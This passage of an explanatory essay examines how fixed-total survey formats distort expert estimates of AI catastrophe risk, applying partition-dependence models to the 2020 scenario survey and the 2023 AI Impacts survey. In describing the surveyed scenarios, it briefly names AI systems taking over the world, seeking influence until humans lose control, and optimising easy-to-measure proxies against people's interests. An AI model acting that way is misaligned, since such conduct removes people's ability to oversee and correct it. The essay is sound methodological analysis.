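The same habit appears when people divide things other than probability. In *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe a common bias in how people spread money, choices or belief over a fixed set of options. This bias could therefore affect a funder twice, first when experts split 100% among the survey's threats and again when the funder splits a budget among its programs.

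### The linear model

A simple formula can represent the pull toward equal shares. Let p be the expert's own view of a threat's share, q the share that the expert states, and k the number of options. Then

q = λ/k + (1 − λ)p

where λ, the **pull weight**, is the share of the answer that comes from the ignorance prior. When λ is 0, experts state exactly what they believe. When λ is 1, they give every option 1/k regardless of what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a model of this kind and presents experiments that support it. It adds the support for an event to a term for the belief that all the options are equally likely.

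Suppose an expert's own view is 50% misaligned AI, 25% misuse, 15% war and 10% other, and λ is 30%. With four options, each stated share is 7.5% plus 0.7 times the expert's own view of that option. Splitting misuse into three options, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and all other misuse, makes six options in total, so each stated share becomes 5% plus 0.7 times the expert's own view. The last column shows the result of splitting misaligned AI into three options instead.

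| Threat | Expert's own view | Stated, four options | Stated, misuse split in three | Stated, misaligned AI split in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 50% | 42.5% | 40% | 50% |
| Misuse | 25% | 25% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| War caused by AI | 15% | 18% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Other | 10% | 14.5% | 12% | 12% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The expert's opinion is the same in every column, but misaligned AI leads misuse by 7.5 points on one six-option list and by 27.5 points on the other. If the pull weight were above 43%, splitting misuse in three would put it ahead of misaligned AI, even though the expert thinks misaligned AI is twice as likely.

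In general, a threat that takes up m of the k options gets

λ × m/k + (1 − λ)p

so its share depends partly on how many lines it occupies. A catch-all occupies only one line, however much it covers. If the survey dropped war from the four-option list, "other" should receive the 18% and 14.5% that war and other got before, or 32.5%. The model gives it 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 27.5%, and the missing 5 points go to misaligned AI and misuse.

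Within a single list that gives each threat one line, the formula keeps the expert's ranking but pulls the shares closer together, raising those below 1/k and lowering those above it. The distortion disappears only if the expert thinks every option is equally likely.

### What the smallest share reveals

The linear model makes it possible to put an upper limit on λ from a single set of answers. No probability is below zero, so (1 − λ)p can't be negative, and every stated share must be at least λ/k. This applies to the smallest share too. Multiplying both sides by k gives

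λ ≤ k × (the smallest share given)

If an expert splits 100% among six options and gives one of them 2%, their pull weight is at most 12%. If they give an option 0%, their pull weight is zero, because any pull toward equal shares would have raised that option above zero.

The upper limit on λ can be far above the true value. In the four-option column of the table, the smallest share is 14.5%, so λ could be as high as 58%, although it is actually 30%. If an expert gives all four options 25%, the limit is 100%, which doesn't narrow the range for λ at all. The expert may know nothing or may have good reasons to think the four threats are equally likely.

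The bound also applies to published medians and means. Every respondent's λ is at most k times the share they gave each option, so the median λ is at most k times the lowest median share, and the mean λ is at most k times the lowest mean share.

By this bound, the pull toward equal shares can't fully explain the fault-tree results. The smallest average share on the full tree was 5.1%, for vandalism, so the students' average λ was at most 7 × 5.1%, or 36%. Pruning left the causes that had filled four of the seven lines with only one line of four. In the linear model, this lowers their combined share by λ × (4/7 − 1/4), which is at most 11 or 12 points. The observed shortfall on the first pruned tree was 33 points. If the model is right, at least about two thirds of that shortfall came from something else, such as forgetting.

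The bound can be misleading. An expert might round 1% down to 0%, which would make λ look like zero. An expert might also rule out one option as absurd and divide the rest almost evenly. The zero would then imply no pull toward equal shares, even though the answers for the other options would change if the list changed.

A more basic problem is that the bound depends on the pull being linear. Another version of the model works in **log-odds**, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For any two options i and j, it says

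ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = (1 − λ) × ln(pᵢ/pⱼ)

Here the pull brings the *ratio* between two options closer to 1, instead of moving each share a fixed part of the way toward 1/k. Suppose an expert's own view of four threats is 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and λ is 50%. The two versions give these answers:

| Expert's own view | Linear model | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 53% | 56.25% |
| 9% | 17% | 18.75% |
| 9% | 17% | 18.75% |
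| 1% | 13% | 6.25% |

Applying the linear bound to the log-odds answers would give λ ≤ 4 × 6.25% = 25%, half the true value. The error can be much larger, because in the log-odds version a threat the expert considers almost impossible gets a share close to zero even when λ is high. A small share in a survey is therefore evidence of a weak pull only if the linear version is roughly right. Asking similar experts about two different lists would measure the pull more directly.

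### When the pull weakens

If people start from equal shares because they lack knowledge, learning about the subject should weaken the pull. See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) tested this in *Between Ignorance and Truth* by controlling what participants could learn. Participants watched a series of objects, such as colored shapes, and then judged how likely particular features were. The researchers had made some features appear more often than others, so they knew the correct answers.

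Suppose that 30% of the objects are red and 30% are triangles, and that there are two colors but four shapes. Under partition dependence, people with a pull weight of 20% would say 34% for red, because its equal share is 50%, but 29% for triangles, because their equal share is 25%. The participants' answers were a compromise between how often a feature had appeared and the equal share suggested by the number of alternatives.

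The bias was smaller among people who were more confident in what they had learned. But when the number of alternatives was especially obvious, the bias was strong and confidence made no difference. This number needed to be obvious only when people gave their answers, not while they were watching the objects. This suggests that the distortion arises when people answer the question, and that a better questionnaire could reduce it without changing what they know.

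These results offer only limited reassurance about AI surveys. Experts know more about AI threats than the public does, and in Fox and Clemen's studies more knowledge meant less bias. But participants who watched hundreds of shapes could learn how often each one appeared, which AI experts can't do for catastrophes. A questionnaire that shows six options above a required total of 100% also makes the number of alternatives very obvious.

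Partition dependence also appears in other kinds of choices. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found it when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over time and chose from a menu. It was weaker among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. But when Feng and colleagues grouped job applicants by gender, nationality or university, people, including experienced human resources professionals, tended to select a more varied set on whichever attribute defined the groups.

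Letting experts give a range, such as 10% to 40%, when they are unsure may not avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) found that people's lower and upper limits also depended on the partition. However, when the wording suggested one partition and the correct one was different, some people widened their range to include both answers. Readers can at least tell from a wide range that the expert was unsure, which they can't tell from a single number.

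### A preregistered replication

Much of this research builds on a 2003 article by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, who changed the partition without showing a list. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, so an equal share is 50%. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, so an equal share is 14%. Both questions describe the same event, but people gave higher answers to the first.

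The original samples were small, with only 42 participants in one study. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans recruited online, after publicly registering their methods and criteria for success. They asked five probability questions. In the table, "two-way" wording suggests that something will or won't happen, and "many-way" wording suggests a longer list of outcomes.

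| Question | Equal share, two-way | Equal share, many-way | Median, two-way | Median, many-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one outcome in seven | 50% | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Sports, one outcome in seven | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Best-performing stock out of 30 | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Weather, five outcomes in seven | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Job offer, one candidate in ten | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

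All five medians moved in the predicted direction. The many-way wording should raise the answer to the weather question about five outcomes in seven, and it did, so the effect isn't simply that people give lower numbers when a question is worded that way. The pull can persist even when people have some relevant information, since it appeared in the job question after participants had read an excerpt from a letter recommending the candidate.

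For the stock question, the difference in medians, 10% against 5%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the averages were only 1.8 points apart. The result for the sports question was borderline. It was significant on the rank-based test that Ding and Feldman treated as the main one (p = 0.02), but a comparison of averages found no clear effect (p = 0.08).

The fourth study also failed to replicate. It tested decisions instead of stated probabilities by having people choose between a safer option and a riskier one with a higher payment that depended on an uncertain event. In 2003, 23% took the riskier option when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Ding and Feldman calculated that 508 participants would have been enough to detect an effect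 as large as the original, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the failure.

These two failures might have the same cause, because the decision study closely resembled the stock question. About 41% of answers to the stock question were within 5 percentage points of 1/30, whichever wording people saw. Perhaps people who read the two-way wording thought of the 30 companies anyway. If so, the wording didn't change the partition, and the question couldn't test the effect of changing it. But this explanation is a guess, because people could also have answered near 3% if they just thought the event was unlikely. Until someone runs the decision study with a different event, there is little reason to believe that partition dependence affects choices of this kind as well as stated numbers.

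Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful" because three of the four studies held up. They acknowledge that they decided to count the first study as a success if two of its three questions succeeded only after seeing the data. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. If people adopted the partition that their wording suggested, the gaps between the averages correspond to pull weights in the linear model from about 4% for the stock question to 47% for the weather question about five outcomes. That range is too wide to justify using a value of λ from one experiment to correct an AI survey.

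The replication also didn't test the fixed-total format, because participants answered one question at a time and never divided 100% among listed threats. An explicit list leaves people less freedom to imagine their own partition, so the pull toward equal shares may be more consistent in a real fixed-total survey. Ding and Feldman describe studies of candy choices that did offer explicit groups, but the results are mixed. People tended to spread their choices across the bowls into which researchers had sorted the candy. One replication with children and adults found no such effect, while another replication did find it.

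### How the two biases relate

The Sunday question is a separate estimate, so separate estimates can be partition dependent too. When an expert considers one threat at a time, the natural partition is "it happens" or "it doesn't", which has an equal share of 50%. Setting k to 2 in the linear model gives

q = λ/2 + (1 − λ)p

This equals Costello and Watts's noise formula, P + d − 2dP, when λ = 2d. A pull toward 50% and random misreadings of memory therefore have the same effect on the average answer to a yes-or-no question, and they produce the same excess when estimates for mutually exclusive threats are added up.

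Splitting a threat raises its combined estimate in both formats, but it lowers the estimates for other threats only when the total is fixed. Suppose the same expert puts the absolute probability of misaligned AI at 5% and of misuse at 2.5%, and the pull weight for separate estimates is 2%. The expert will state 5.9% for misaligned AI and 3.45% for misuse. If the survey instead asks about three mutually exclusive kinds of misuse, those estimates will sum to 5.45%, which adds 2 points to the total, but the estimate for misaligned AI will still be 5.9%. In the fixed-total example, splitting misuse into three raised its share from 25% to 32.5% and lowered every other threat's share by 2.5 points.

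When experts estimate each threat separately, a sum that is too high can at least alert readers to the distortion. Fixing the total at 100% removes that warning and spreads the distortion to threats whose wording did not change.

Random error could even produce the pull toward equal shares. Imagine that an expert asked for a fixed total first makes a noisy estimate of each threat on its own. The estimates sum to more than 100%, so the expert scales them all down in proportion. If d is the chance of a misreading, the average estimates before scaling sum to 1 + (k − 2)d. Dividing each average by that sum gives exactly the linear model, with

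λ = kd / (1 + (k − 2)d)

If d is 5%, the pull weight λ is 18% for four options, 25% for six and 57% for 24. This is only one possible account of what experts do, and it can't explain why the fault-tree students gave "all other problems" less than an equal share. But if it is partly right, λ grows with the length of the list rather than being a fixed trait of a person or panel, so a value measured on a short list would be too low for a long one.

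Support theory links the two biases in another way, because naming a threat increases its support, which also raises its share of a fixed total. The Stanford doctors in Redelmeier and colleagues' experiment may have moved probability to the newly listed diagnoses because the list reminded them of those diagnoses, because it had more lines, or both. A survey could test whether the extra lines matter on their own by splitting an option without reminding experts of anything new. For example, it could replace "misuse of AI" with "misuse of AI in an even-numbered year" and "misuse of AI in an odd-numbered year". If the combined share for misuse rose, the extra line would be the likely cause.

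A survey designer can't avoid the pull toward equal shares just by choosing a sensible list of threats. Listing threats at the same level of detail makes comparisons fairer, but those threats can still differ greatly in probability, and the pull will make them look more alike. A list leaves an expert's answers unchanged only if that expert considers all its options equally likely. The designer would have to know the expert's answers in advance to write such a list, and an expert who disagreed would need a different one.

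## The 2020 survey that split AI catastrophe among six options

In August 2020, three researchers asked specialists in AI safety and governance to divide 100% among six possible causes of an AI catastrophe, and the average answers were close to equal shares. The specialists may have started from equal shares and adjusted too little, an effect called partition dependence. They may also have held strong but conflicting views that canceled out in the averages.

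*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports that 75 of the 135 researchers invited replied. Clarke and colleagues invited people at a dozen organizations that work on AI risk, along with some independent researchers. Critics had questioned the original accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and others had proposed new ones, mostly in blog posts. The survey was meant to find out which of these the field found most likely. Clarke and colleagues published summary statistics but not the individual answers.

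### Five scenarios and "other"

Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then give a probability to each of these options:

- "Superintelligence", named after a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
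- Part 1 of the same essay: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: someone intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.
- Other scenarios.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates easy-to-measure goals in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) with the example of a robot police officer ordered to reduce the crime rate. The robot might make crimes as hard as possible to report.

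Here are the results next to the ignorance prior:

| | Equal shares | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 16.7% | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 16.7% | 20% | 25% |
| The three misaligned-AI scenarios together | 50% | 50% | not published |

The medians are lower than the means because a few respondents gave very high shares. The means for the five named scenarios are all within about two points of an equal share, which is one sixth. The median respondent also gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined 50%, the same total they would get from someone who knew nothing and split the 100% equally among the six options.

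The published means add up to slightly more than 100%. One reason may be that Clarke and colleagues told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Someone who skipped one would have had five options left, and an equal split would have given each 20%.

### Evidence against a strong pull

The individual answers were much less even than the averages. Among the respondents, 77% gave some scenario 5% or less. In the linear model, a respondent's pull weight (λ) is at most six times the smallest share, so theirs was at most 30%. Another 19% gave some scenario between 5% and 10%, which limits their λ to 60%. Even if the remaining 4% had a λ of 100%, the average across all respondents would be at most

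0.77 × 30% + 0.19 × 60% + 0.04 × 100% = 38.5%

A very large share limits the pull as well. Since no expert's own view can exceed 100%, a stated share q implies

λ ≤ (1 − q) × k/(k − 1)

For each scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more. Nobody can give 70% to two options, so at least five different people answered this way. With six options, each of these people had a λ of at most 0.3 × 6/5 = 36%.

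A pull of that size could not have hidden a clear favorite. If everyone had a λ of 30% and respondents' own views gave one scenario an average of 50%, its average stated share would have been 40%. With the same λ, stated averages of 15%, 18% and 25% imply that respondents' own views averaged 14%, 19% and 29%. In the linear model, the similar averages come mainly from disagreement among respondents.

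Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement by the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean for that option. This distance ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the options and was 13 for "Superintelligence". They compared this with six equally large camps, each certain of a different option, which would give about 28 points. The linear pull multiplies each distance by 1 − λ. If λ were 30%, the experts' own views on "Superintelligence" would average about 19 points from the mean, so the format would have made the experts seem to agree more than they did.

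### What random answers would look like

Spread-out answers may not reflect well-formed opinions. Respondents rated their confidence in their estimates from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6, and the median was 2. This is a reason to compare the results with those from 75 people who answered at random.

If every way of dividing 100% among six options is equally likely, the chance that one particular option gets more than x is (1 − x)⁵, and the chance that all six do is (1 − 6x)⁵. For x = 5%, the second chance is 17%, so 83% of random answers would give at least one option 5% or less.

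| | Random answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median share for one option | 12.9% | 10% to 12.5%; "other" 20% |
| Middle half of the answers for one option | 6% to 24% | 5% to 20% for "Superintelligence" |
| Average distance from the mean | 11 points | 9 to 18 points |
| Gave 5% or less to at least one option | 83% | 77% |
| Gave 5% or less to at least two | 42% | 51% |
| Gave 10% or less to at least one | 99% | 96% |
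| Gave 10% or less to at least two | 86% | 89% |
| Gave 10% or less to at least three | 48% | 64% |
| Shares of 70% or more among 75 people | about 1 | at least 5 |

Most of the rows are close. Clarke and colleagues claim there was considerable disagreement, partly because 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. That figure is weak evidence, because almost any uneven split of 100% among six options includes a share that small, even one showing only a mild preference, such as 25/20/15/15/15/10.

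The last two rows are better evidence that respondents held real opinions. Random answers would rarely produce five shares of 70% or more and would include three small shares less often. People who strongly favor one or two scenarios give answers like these.

Differences between groups of respondents support the same conclusion. Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about failures to control what AI systems optimize. Everyone saw the same list, so neither the list nor random answering explains why these groups differed. But the differences were small, roughly 10% versus 15%, and might show only that people overrate the problem they work on.

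### Why one list can't settle the matter

The limits on λ hold only if the pull is linear. In the log-odds version, an expert with a λ of 50% whose own estimates are 64%, 16%, 8%, 8%, 3% and 1% would state about 39%, 20%, 14%, 14%, 8% and 5%. This expert would be among the 77% who gave some scenario 5% or less, even though the pull would have lowered their estimate for the leading scenario from 64% to 39%.

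Even if the linear model is right, λ can't be determined from one list. Suppose a respondent states 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%. If λ is 0, those shares are the respondent's own view. If λ is 30%, that view is about 50%, 21%, 14%, 7%, 7% and 0%. Both fit the answer exactly, because six shares that must total 100% provide only five independent numbers, and there are six unknowns, five in the respondent's own view plus λ.

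The 50% for misaligned AI is a special case. Equal shares would also give the three scenarios 50%, so the linear model says

50% = λ × 50% + (1 − λ)p

and the solution is p = 50% for any λ below 100%. The match with the ignorance prior looks suspicious, but in this model it means that the pull did *not* distort the median respondent's total. The total could still be too high for a different reason, because unpacking misaligned AI into three scenarios may have raised its support. To find out, researchers would have to give similar experts a second list that merges the three.

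### The negative correlation that a fixed total builds in

After the results appeared, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether people who favored one scenario also tended to favor another. Clarke replied that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". When answers must add up to a fixed total, unrelated views produce a *negative* correlation instead of the usual correlation near zero.

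If one respondent gives 10 more points to war than another does, the other five options must lose 10 points between them, or 2 points each on average. The general result follows from the fact that the total never varies. Let each of k options have variance σ² across respondents, and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of options. The variance of the total is

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = 0

so

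ρ = −1/(k − 1)

If all options vary equally, the average correlation between them is −0.2 for six options and −0.33 for four. For two options, it is always −1. If some options vary more than others, the average correlation, weighted by the options' standard deviations, is at least as negative. This result is exact only when everyone answers every option, so the rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios may have weakened the negative correlation here.

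A correlation of −0.2 between misuse and "Superintelligence" would therefore not show that the field is divided into misuse and superintelligence camps. With 75 respondents, a correlation of about −0.23 is statistically significant by the usual test, which compares it with zero. The fixed total alone brings the correlation for an average pair close to that threshold. The bias also hides real agreement. Experts who think AI systems are hard to control may consider both "Superintelligence" and influence-seeking AI more likely than their colleagues do. A correlation near zero between those two shares would already be higher than the format would produce by itself.

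A fixed total can also make one disagreement look like six. Imagine two experts who both think that the other five options are equally likely:

| | War | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 19% |
| Second expert | 70% | 6% |

The two experts' answers differ by 13 points on misuse and on every other option except war. But if both put the absolute probability of each of those five at 1%, the first expert's absolute probability for war is about 0.3% and the second's is about 12%, so they disagree only about war. The wide spread of answers on all six options therefore doesn't show that experts disagree about six separate risks. Separate estimates of absolute probability could have shown where they disagreed.

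### Overlapping scenarios and a large catch-all

Three of the six options describe misaligned AI, and two of those come from Christiano's essay. Someone who read that essay as a single story about losing control would have given it one option. Someone else might have divided misuse into terrorism and dictatorship, which Alexander mentions as separate possibilities. Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, so the topics people had written about most got more options.

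Some descriptions included rules to prevent overlap. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" excluded cases in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurred, and the misuse option excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. No rule separated "Superintelligence" from Part 2, or war from misaligned AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that routes to catastrophe need not be mutually exclusive. For example, competitive pressure may weaken safeguards. If two states at war rush out an AI system that then takes over, one expert might count the scenario under war and another under "Superintelligence". They would seem to disagree even though they expect the same events.

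Several respondents told the researchers that the scenarios weren't mutually exclusive. Test users had given conflicting advice on this before the launch, and more than once the researchers made a change for one tester that the next asked them to undo.

The definition of the catastrophe was also unclear. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader noted that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if one had been built. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, and one respondent remembered being unsure. The "war" option covered only wars that AI had made worse, so this one would belong under "other". Respondents may have given different shares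 to "other" partly because they read the definition differently.

"Other" received the highest median and mean. The experts gave it well over an equal share, whereas the students who saw the full fault tree gave "all other problems" 7.8%, about half an equal share. The experts evidently didn't assume that the list was complete. Some described further scenarios in their comments, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up.

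The 25% given to "other" may still have been too low. Three of the five named scenarios come from texts published in 2018 or 2019, so a survey in 2017 might have listed only "Superintelligence", misuse and "other". "Other" should then have received everything that the 2020 respondents gave to war and to Christiano's two scenarios, but the fault-tree experiment suggests that much of it would have gone to "Superintelligence" and misuse.

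New scenarios may also explain why 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may have come to think another scenario would happen first, without finding "Superintelligence" less plausible. If respondents were thinking of conditional shares, the new scenarios could also have lowered its share without changing its absolute probability.

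Clarke and colleagues advise readers to treat the findings cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many, and say they would do many things differently in another survey. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they chose what to report after seeing the data. They still think their main findings hold. Respondents rated their confidence on a separate scale, so the finding that it was low doesn't depend on making the estimates add up to 100%. The finding that the scenarios received similar estimates is less secure, because it applies to those six options and might not hold for a different list.

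### How readers took the flat result

Alexander announced the winner as "Nobody in particular!", which surprised him because he had expected war and misuse to rank above more speculative scenarios. People could cause a disaster with AI before any superintelligence existed, he reasoned. He concluded that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong. The answers support this in the sense that individuals favored different scenarios. They don't show that the typical expert found all the scenarios about equally likely.

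Alexander also wrote that people in the field mostly give about a 10% chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. The 10% was the median answer to a broader question about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including war, misuse and futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of its potential. The typical estimate for extinction from misaligned AI should be lower, but nobody can work it out from the published medians.

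The list of answers may also have affected the overall probability. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about a separate survey by Bensinger, one of the researchers reported that the 2020 survey's mean was 23% and its median 10%. Bensinger pointed out that respondents had picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could suggest that low answers were normal. Bensinger's own survey simply asked for a probability, and the mean was 40% and the median 30%, even though its question was narrower because it left out misuse. A narrower question should get a lower answer, so something else must have differed.

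The menu isn't the only possible explanation for the difference between the two surveys. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, whose staff gave very high estimates, compared with 1 of 43 in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. Excluding MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers Bensinger's median only slightly, to 26%, but the two surveys also approached different organizations. The comparison suggests the menu might matter, but it can't show how much.

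In 2023, Maxime Riché tried to use the shares to set priorities. Riché matched each scenario to a field of work and asked whether the survey implied that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and misuse prevention were within a factor of ten of each other in importance. Clarke doubted that it did, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché replied that uncertainty was no reason to discard the survey unless someone had better data.

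Riché has a point, since funders have to decide somehow, and spreading money across several risks is sensible when experts disagree. But a result "within a factor of ten" would be likely even if most experts thought the risks differed by more than that. Averaging brings the options closer together whenever experts favor different ones. In the linear model with six options and a λ of 30%, each respondent's stated shares must fall between 5% and 75% even before averaging, so no two options can differ by more than a factor of 15.

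*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still listed the question of which scenarios experts find most plausible as a gap in existing surveys. In 2026, Kauk asked language models the closest later version of the 2020 question, but each model chose a single cause, so their answers can't show whether a different list would have changed the shares that human experts gave in 2020.

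## One survey of AI researchers that used both formats

Clarke and colleagues gave everyone the same list in the same format. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, comes closer to comparing formats. In 2023, nearly every respondent both split a fixed total among possible outcomes and separately estimated the chance of similar catastrophes. The separate estimates were higher on average, though a tendency to split the total equally would seem to produce the opposite result.

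AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and in March 2026 the creator of a Manifold prediction market about them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for them. So the 2023 survey is the latest with published results. Its answers predate three years of rapid AI progress, so the risk estimates may be out of date, but they can still show how the two formats differ.

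For the 2023 survey, the researchers wrote to every author they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. They got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted. Unlike the respondents to the 2020 survey, most were not safety specialists. Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

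### Five outcomes and three direct questions

In the fixed-total question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people:

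| Long-run impact | Equal share | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| Sum | 100% | 75% | 100% |

At the end of the survey, each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned direct questions. The general question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year limit to the general question.

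| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct, inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Direct, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the direct answers as close to the allocated ones. The medians are close, but the mean for the general question is almost twice the allocated mean. The formats differ mainly in how many people gave high answers.

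### Why the allocated mean should have been higher

Suppose 16.2% is respondents' true average estimate. With five options, an equal share is 20%, so in the linear model the allocated mean should fall between 16.2% and 20%. A pull weight (λ) of 30% would make it 17.3%. The actual allocated mean was 9%, and the standard error of the 16.2% is about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

But the direct answers may be distorted too, toward the 50% equal share of a yes-or-no question. If λ is the same in both formats and p is the average of respondents' own views, then

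9% = λ × 20% + (1 − λ)p

16.2% = λ × 50% + (1 − λ)p

Subtracting one from the other gives λ = 24%, so p is about 5.5%. On this account, both formats overstated the risk, and the direct question overstated it more.

The exact fit proves little, because two equations with two unknowns usually have a solution. The account also fails if everyone has the same λ, because with a λ of 24% every answer to the direct question would be at least 12%, and half the respondents gave 5% or less.

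Perhaps the pull affects only some people. The means would be the same if 24% of respondents had no idea and answered 50% to the direct question and 20% to each of the five outcomes. But the allocated answers make this unlikely. About 10% of respondents gave the worst outcome 25% or more, according to Grace and colleagues, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If another 24% gave it exactly 20%, only about 4% would be left for all the other answers from 10% up to 25%, which is very few for a range that includes 10% itself. A weaker version of this pattern is still possible. The anonymized answers are public, so researchers could check whether those who answered 50% at the end had split the five outcomes evenly.

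The simple prediction also depends on the pull being linear. In the log-odds version, high answers can fall a long way while answers near zero barely rise. Suppose 22% of respondents think the worst outcome has a 70% chance, the other 78% think it has a 1% chance, and everyone considers the other four outcomes equally likely. Their own views average 16.2%, but with a λ of 30% their stated shares average 14.0%. The fixed total lowers the mean even though an equal share would be 20%. No value of λ takes the average in this example below 13%, so a log-odds pull probably could not produce 9% on its own.

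The 2022 survey makes a stable format effect less plausible. The allocated mean was 14% that year, and the mean for the general direct question was 15.7%. By 2023, the allocated mean had fallen by five points, while the direct mean had hardly changed. Fitting the equations above to these means would require a λ of about 6% in 2022 and 24% in 2023. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, but a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have put their mean at about 21%, roughly three standard errors above the observed mean.

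Something else probably changed between the two years. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the other respondents. AI Impacts also mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions, which might have affected one format more than the other.

### Differences in wording, condition and position

The two questions describe slightly different events. "Extremely bad" could include a permanent worldwide dictatorship run by humans, which might not count as the disempowerment of the species. Someone who expects AI systems to take over and treat people well would count that as disempowerment, but might call its overall impact neutral or even good. Only this second mismatch would make the direct answers higher. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and some respondents wrote in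 about risks other than extinction.

The fixed-total question also offered "on balance bad" as a milder alternative, and respondents gave it 18% on average. Someone imagining a severe but not quite terminal catastrophe could assign it to that category. The direct question had no such option, so that person had to either count the catastrophe fully or leave it out.

If more capable AI is more dangerous, the assumption that machines will someday outperform people at everything should have raised the allocated figure. The assumption could have lowered the figure only by excluding catastrophes in which weaker AI destroys or disempowers humanity first. That effect would have to be very large. Suppose respondents think there is a 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and a 9% chance of catastrophe if it does. This contributes 8.1 percentage points to the overall risk. For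 the overall risk to reach 16.2%, they would also have to believe there is an 81% chance that AI causes a catastrophe if such machines never exist.

The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents met the fixed-total question within the first few pages and the direct question at the end. By then they had spent most of the survey thinking about advanced AI, and about half had presumably read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for why it might be dangerous. This could have raised their estimates or had little effect. People could also have repeated their earlier number to look consistent. Nobody received the questions in the opposite order, so the published results can't separate the effect of order from the effect of format.

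Of the respondents, 97% answered the fixed-total question and 95% answered a direct one, which rules out the explanation that many unconcerned people quit before the direct question.

### A part that seemed likelier than the whole

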